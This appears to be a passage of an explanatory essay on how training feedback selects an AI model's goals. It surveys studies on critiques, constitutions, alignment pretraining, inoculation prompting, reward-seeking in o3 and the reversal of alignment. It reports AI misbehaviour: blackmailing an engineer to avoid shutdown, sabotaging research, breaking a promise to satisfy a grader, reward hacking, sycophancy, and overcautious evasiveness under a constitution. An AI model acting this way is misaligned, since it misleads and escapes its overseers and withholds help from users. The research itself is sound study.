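A short remark can convey this much only because the model already understands it. A network that had never learned what a court case is could learn little from the sentence except the order of its words. However, a model that aims at approval can learn to predict the rater's reasons as well as their choices.

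Luo and colleagues tested verbal feedback by having a Qwen2.5 base model with 7 billion weights answer maths problems while a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, wrote a critique of each answer. They then trained the Qwen model to produce the answer when given the problem and the critique. The ideal result of this training is

new(answer | problem, critique) ∝ old(answer | problem) · P(critique | problem, answer).

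To get good answers from the trained model, a user puts a favourable critique before the problem. In a second stage, the researchers had the model answer problems this way, collected new critiques of those answers and trained it on them again.

Training on critiques from GPT-5-nano raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 38.7%. Training on numerical scores from the same model raised it to 38.4%, so the critiques had no clear advantage. Maths may be a poor test of critiques, since most of what matters about a solution is whether it is right. The content of the critiques did affect the trained model's answers. On one benchmark, it scored 68.5% with a favourable critique placed before the problem and 17.1% with a scathing one, compared with 63.8% for the base model. Training on critiques of bad answers had evidently taught the model to produce bad answers when given a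 scathing critique.

The wording of a critique can fit several concepts too. Favourable critiques often praised answers for being concise, which a person would take to mean that they didn't waste words. In the second stage, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, until the researchers removed the critiques that mentioned length. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models may learn to follow any critique, even an incorrect one. A sentence can teach a model more than a verdict can, so a mistaken sentence can also mislead it more.

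### Written principles

A developer can write down the principles that verdicts should follow once, instead of explaining every verdict. In Anthropic's method for this, Constitutional AI, one model compares pairs of answers using a written principle. A second model learns to predict those comparisons and then supplies the rewards for training a third.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how much text this takes. One of their constitutions had four principles for each of five unwanted traits, such as a stated desire for power. The other had nine principles, each a different wording of the question of which answer was best for humanity. Those nine come to about 1,000 characters, or at most about 8,000 bits. In one test, they used the same questions and answers with both constitutions, so only the principles differed.

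On some traits, the general constitution did nearly as well as the specific one. It did worst on insistence on having a self-identity, where the resulting model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, not far above chance. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is too weakly connected to the good of humanity.

The general principles seemed to work on these traits only when the model that learned from the comparisons had 175 billion weights. Smaller versions, with 6.4 to 52 billion, learned from exactly the same comparisons, which the same large model had made. The feedback was therefore identical, but the smaller models couldn't pick up the concept behind it. This is what one would expect if feedback mostly points to understanding that the learner has to supply. (Smaller models did learn to recognise more ordinary kinds of harm.)

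Even in the largest model, the principles didn't fully separate being good for humanity from the close concept of avoiding risk. A model rewarded only for being good for humanity became evasive after about 250 training steps, telling users to consult experts and offering little else. Under several of the nine principles, the better answer is the less risky or threatening one, so an assistant that does almost nothing satisfies them. The drafters presumably thought that being useful was also good for humanity, but they didn't write that into the principles. Adding human comparisons of helpfulness prevented the evasiveness.

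A longer text can settle more of these questions in advance, and Kundu and colleagues conclude that specific principles still give finer control. Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave is about 100 pages, a few hundred times as long as their nine principles, and it includes reasons for much of its guidance. A reason can cover cases that a rule doesn't mention. For example, an assistant told to keep a file private because it contains patients' names has some idea of how to treat other files that contain them.

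But no document can cover everything, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that an AI constitution has to guide conduct in a much broader field than a political one. A long document also gives developers more to check. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it.

### Changing the prior

When no feedback separates two concepts, we can only change the prior. Pretraining text about AI systems helps shape that prior, and so affects how an assistant later behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added invented research papers, news articles and stories in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well. These made up about 1% of the training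 data. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model had to choose between making its successor faithful to the developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to the model's own.

On scenarios like those in the added documents, the ordinary base model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with those documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. The fall from 45% to 9% raises the odds of the good choice from about 1.2:1 to about 10:1, a shift of about 3 bits. Removing most discussion of AI from the pretraining text lowered the 45% rate only to 31%.

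The researchers then gave both models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the other model chose it 9% of the time. This was a lot of feedback, but its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic text. Few of them would have distinguished an assistant that avoids power from one that seeks it.

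Pretraining text has a considerable advantage over comparisons because it can describe situations that developers can't safely stage and raters may never see, such as a real opportunity to escape human control. But multiple-choice questions are weak evidence about what a model would do in such a situation, because a model that has read thousands of stories about well-behaved AI systems may just know which option such a system would pick. Tice and colleagues' models were too small for realistic tests in which they would have to act. The researchers also trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The added text did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

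A developer can also change what the training examples imply without changing the prior. Suppose the developer wants a playful style that isn't terse, but the only playful examples available are very brief. If a terse character would give a brief reply 80% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time, each brief reply provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of evidence for the terse character. But if the prompt says "answer briefly", both characters would probably comply, so the reply provides almost no evidence about which one is speaking. Inoculation prompting adds such an instruction during training and leaves it out afterwards. It uses the same effect as the control in which users asked for insecure code for a class.

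*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested nearly this with 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for testing. A model trained with an instruction to be brief became almost as playful as one trained without it, but learned almost none of the brevity. The instruction can also be too strong. In one case, it called for more of a trait than the training examples showed, and the model ended up with less of that trait than it had before training. This fits the persona account, since a reply less brief than the prompt requires is evidence against a terse character.

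The unwanted trait doesn't disappear, however. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved normally without that instruction, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The training had tied the malicious behaviour to certain prompts, much as the poisoned recipes had tied it to the sea. The developer also has to know which trait to name in the instruction, which is hard when the problem is a correlation nobody has noticed.

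### Inspecting what the feedback favours

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for unnoticed correlations in Dolci, the public dataset used for Olmo 3's post-training. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features in a Llama model and grouped the features that tended to occur together. Then they checked which groups were more active on the preferred answers than on the rejected ones. For example, if preferred answers to physics questions contain more praise for the user's ideas, training on them may teach the model to flatter amateur physicists.

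They then trained the model and compared its answers before and after. For features that mattered across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group changed (an R² of 0.9). For features tied to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%. Many of those kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, as rare as the disagreements in the earlier example. They also found in the audit that some comparisons rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and training on the dataset did make the model more likely to comply.

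Once an audit has found an unwanted concept, a developer can subtract it from the reward. If s(x, y) measures how strongly answer y to prompt x expresses the concept, the corrected reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, this was the method that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues got no consistent improvement from inoculation prompting on the same problem.

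The correction often affected neighbouring concepts too. When the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold type, most methods also reduced others, such as emojis and tables. They had less success with four behaviours that occurred only with particular kinds of prompt, including flattery in physics. Their best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented web links. General sycophancy was also hard to reduce, because the model was already highly sycophantic before preference tuning. Strengthening the correction only brought sycophancy back to about that level, and it lowered the model's scores on other tasks. Subtracting a concept from the reward can keep the model from learning it from the comparisons, but here it did little to remove what the model had already learned.

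*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gives another reason for caution about such tools. Researchers often test them on models they have trained to behave in some odd way. The paper found that how easily a tool detects the behaviour depends strongly on the training method and on how the researchers generated the data. A tool that works on one such model may therefore fail on another that behaves much the same.

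Even an accurate audit doesn't distinguish what a model represents from what it pursues. Bhalla and colleagues measured features of answers, and if two concepts fit the comparisons equally well, the features for both would be more active on the preferred answers. Developers could use the audit to list "good for the user" and "approved by the rater" as candidates, but not to predict which one the model would come to pursue. Finding both features active after training wouldn't show this either, because a model that aims at approval still needs to understand what is good for the user. The list is useful mainly because it lets developers write cases where the two concepts imply different answers. Specialists can judge some of these cases for training, and developers can keep the rest to test what the model does.

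## Whether a goal set by little feedback lasts

Tests on held-out cases show which concept governs a model when it is tested. Afterwards, developers may train the model further, users will put it in situations nobody tested, and a capable model may think about its goals and revise them. A goal could survive new situations but change under further training, or survive both but change when the model reflects on it.

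On the selection view, if 20 bits of feedback are enough to make the intended concept govern a model, another 20 bits during further training might be enough to make a different concept govern it.

### Bits needed and bits supplied

Under the odds rule, this follows only if developers stop giving feedback soon after the intended concept takes the lead. Suppose the concept starts 10 bits behind a rival and feedback supplies 20 bits in its favour, putting it 10 bits ahead. Then 10 bits of contrary evidence would make the two equally likely. But in the earlier example with specialist labellers, 200,000 comparisons put the intended concept about 500 bits ahead, so it would take about 500 bits of contrary evidence to cancel the lead. By this rule, even if a selection took little feedback to make, each further label that supports it makes it harder to reverse.

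Gradient descent may not accumulate evidence this way. It hardly changes a model that already gives the preferred answers, so the last 100,000 comparisons may do little to protect the intended concept. The rival concept also remains in the model, and picking it out probably still takes about as few bits as before. Researchers can test this by training models for different lengths of time and then trying to reverse the training.

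### The pull of pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in *Language Models Resist Alignment* and found that the more they trained a model towards a behaviour, the faster it lost that behaviour when they trained it the other way. This is the opposite of what the odds rule predicts.

Since a model that predicts a text well can store it in few bits, they treat training on several datasets as compressing them all together. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it does best overall by favouring the largest dataset. When somebody adds a little new data, the model's fit to each older dataset gets worse, by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

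|D_pre| · ΔKL_pre ≈ |D_post| · ΔKL_post

Here |D| is the size of the pretraining or post-training dataset, and ΔKL is the increase in the KL divergence between the model's distribution and that dataset's. ΔKL is larger for the smaller dataset, much as the weaker of two springs joined end to end stretches further under the same force. Olmo 3 had about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 45 billion tokens of post-training data, so its fit to the post-training data should worsen roughly 130 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

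The proof assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together and that the data follow a particular statistical distribution. In real training, the model learns from the datasets one after another, which could give the latest one much more influence than its size suggests. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues finetuned Llama models and saved three versions of each during finetuning. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and later versions on answers written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text) in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Earlier versions may also write more predictable text, which would lower the loss even if the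 models had no tendency to return to their earlier behaviour.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues tested reversal more directly. They finetuned two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but became negative faster and ended up more negative than the others. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models for safe conversation and then reversed the training.

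The initial decline was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). But larger models with more pretraining may learn faster from any data, whether or not they tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. In the grammar experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples to switch rules. Either explanation supports the reversibility inference, but only a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour would make the intended goal less stable than its rivals. These models are also small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to test the effect throughout pretraining and alignment.

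### Narrow training and what it leaves behind

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the reversal experiments on newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Behaviour again returned quickly to its starting level, regardless of how long the original training had lasted. This confirms that reversal is easy but gives less support to the claim that longer training makes it faster. Reversal also worked in the other direction, as models trained into emergent misalignment behaved well again after a few training steps on benign answers.

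Their explanation doesn't mention the size of the pretraining data. Let s be the probability that the model's answer shows the trained behaviour. Let aᵢ be the probability of token i in answers that show it, bᵢ its probability in answers that don't, and pᵢ its share of the new training data. In the simplest case, where the two kinds of answer use different tokens and training on one token doesn't affect others,

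change in s ∝ s(1 − s) · [ (1 − s) Σ bᵢ² − s Σ aᵢ² + Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) pᵢ ].

The last sum represents the push from the new data. The other two terms depend only on what the model already does, and they pull it away from a behaviour that it shows often and always in the same form. Suppose s is 0.9, good answers always open with the same token, and bad answers open with any of ten tokens equally often. The pull is then 0.01 − 0.9 = −0.89. If good answers also open with any of ten tokens equally often, the pull is only 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08.

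The formula predicts that varied training lasts longer than narrow training. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe replies, ranging from a single fixed template to a wide mixture of styles. Models trained on the narrower sets started out less safe. They also lost their safety faster than other models that were equally safe, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. Unrelated data don't teach the opposite behaviour, so fast learning alone can't easily explain this result. It suggests that a developer who wants a goal to last should vary the feedback, since collecting more of the same may add little.

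Reversal doesn't erase the original training, however. The researchers trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the original training had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This happened with both good and bad behaviour, so a model that has recovered from misalignment may relapse after a few steps of bad training, even if it passes behavioural tests. These results come from supervised finetuning on limited data, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether their theory holds at industrial scale or for training on preferences.

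### Undoing emergent misalignment

This ease of reversal can also help developers. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned from training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples (the paper's summary table lists 200) reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5% after the same number of training steps.

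That is a fiftieth of the number of examples that caused the problem. The odds rule would not predict this if each secure example counted about as much as each insecure one. The result makes more sense if the insecure code only weakened a character that OpenAI's much longer post-training had established, so that a little training was enough to restore it. In that case, the experiment shows that a recent, narrow change is easy to undo, which is reassuring about how well the older, broader change lasts.

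On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps of further training. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so it apparently kept more of that narrow habit even after losing the broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues caution that so little training may not reverse other kinds of misalignment. Small amounts of further training can also weaken the refusals that developers have trained into a model.

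### Rewards that keep arriving

After preference tuning has selected a concept, a long reinforcement-learning run can supply millions of rewards. If the tasks' scorers are imperfect, those rewards may favour "get a high score" over "do the task".

Suppose that preference tuning left the intended concept 500 bits ahead of a rival concept, and that a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's follows, with about 5.3 million attempts. If the model fools the scorer in one attempt in 10,000, it does so about 530 times. At 3 bits each, these cases add about 1,590 bits to the rival, about three times the original lead, so even a scorer that is right 99.99% of the time can reverse the selection.

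But rewards strengthen only what the model does, so if it never tries to fool the scorer, those 530 cases don't arise. A well-chosen goal could therefore prevent later rewards from favouring a rival goal. This protection is weakest when the model explores widely, because it may cheat by accident and be rewarded for it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3. The versions came from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers wanted to know whether each version did what its developers wanted or what it believed its grader would reward.

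They changed those beliefs by finetuning copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. Another copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then got a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but which it could complete only by breaking that promise.

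| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | about 1 bit |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | about 6 bits |

The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 coding tests. On average, the grader's supposed preferences influenced later versions more. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. When the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, the results changed much less during training, so the increase wasn't simply due to later versions absorbing documents better.

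This experiment shows that task rewards can strengthen a closely related concept that nobody meant to teach. It can't show that they overturned an intended goal selected by earlier feedback, because the run included no safety training. Rewarding outright cheating seems to strengthen the unintended concept further. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, in which training that rewarded cheating made a model behave worse on unrelated prompts.

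More training may not remove this concept once a model has it, since correctly predicting what the grader will reward earns full reward. If developers penalise the model for some misbehaviour, it may learn only that this grader penalises that behaviour.

Anthropic had more encouraging results with Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. They report that the resulting improvement in the models' conduct persisted through reinforcement learning, and that the conduct even kept improving. The effect of Tice and colleagues' pretraining documents also lasted through later post-training.

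The difference from o3 may come from the rewards. Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so the model can keep receiving feedback in favour of the intended concept alongside the other task rewards. The effects of some methods may not last. In a separate report on using AI agents to correct alignment failures, Anthropic says it didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

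### Conduct in new situations

Kutasov and colleagues also measured how far good conduct carries over to situations unlike those in training. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios very similar to the tests, in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

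A different dataset, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and Claude advised them, achieved the same result with 3 million tokens. The model also did better than the others on a broader audit of its behaviour, even though its training looked much less like the tests. Examples of resisting blackmail fit both "act ethically" and "act ethically in stories like this one", while thoughtful advice on many kinds of problem fits the narrower concept less well.

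Production models showed a similar contrast. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't receive it. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI had a name other than Claude. Some of its good conduct seems to have depended on playing one character, which it could stop doing.

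Researchers can test whether a goal persists in a new situation only if they have thought of that situation. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

### The model's own reflection

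These experiments test whether a goal persists in new situations and under further training, but none checked whether a model keeps its goals after examining them at length. Reflection could change a goal without new feedback, because a model can work out consequences of its concepts that never came up in training. If Dearnaley is right about the basin of attraction, a model with roughly the intended goal would use reflection to improve that goal. A model that aims at approval might instead conclude that misleading the rater is the easiest way to get approval.

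One transcript from the o3 experiment comes close to addressing this question. The model recalled that OpenAI's leadership would treat any broken promise as a failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't finish the task. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail that answer, so it made the promise and broke it. Thinking about the conflict did not lead it back to what its developers wanted. But the researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it may not be typical, and the model's reasoning was about what would be rewarded, not whether reward was worth pursuing.

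Developers already turn a limited form of reflection into training data. To produce the advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude review each draft answer against the relevant part of its constitution and rewrite it. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Claude's judgment of what its principles require thus became feedback for training another model. If Claude had learned a concept slightly different from the intended one, its rewrites would have taught that concept, and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would not have noticed the error.
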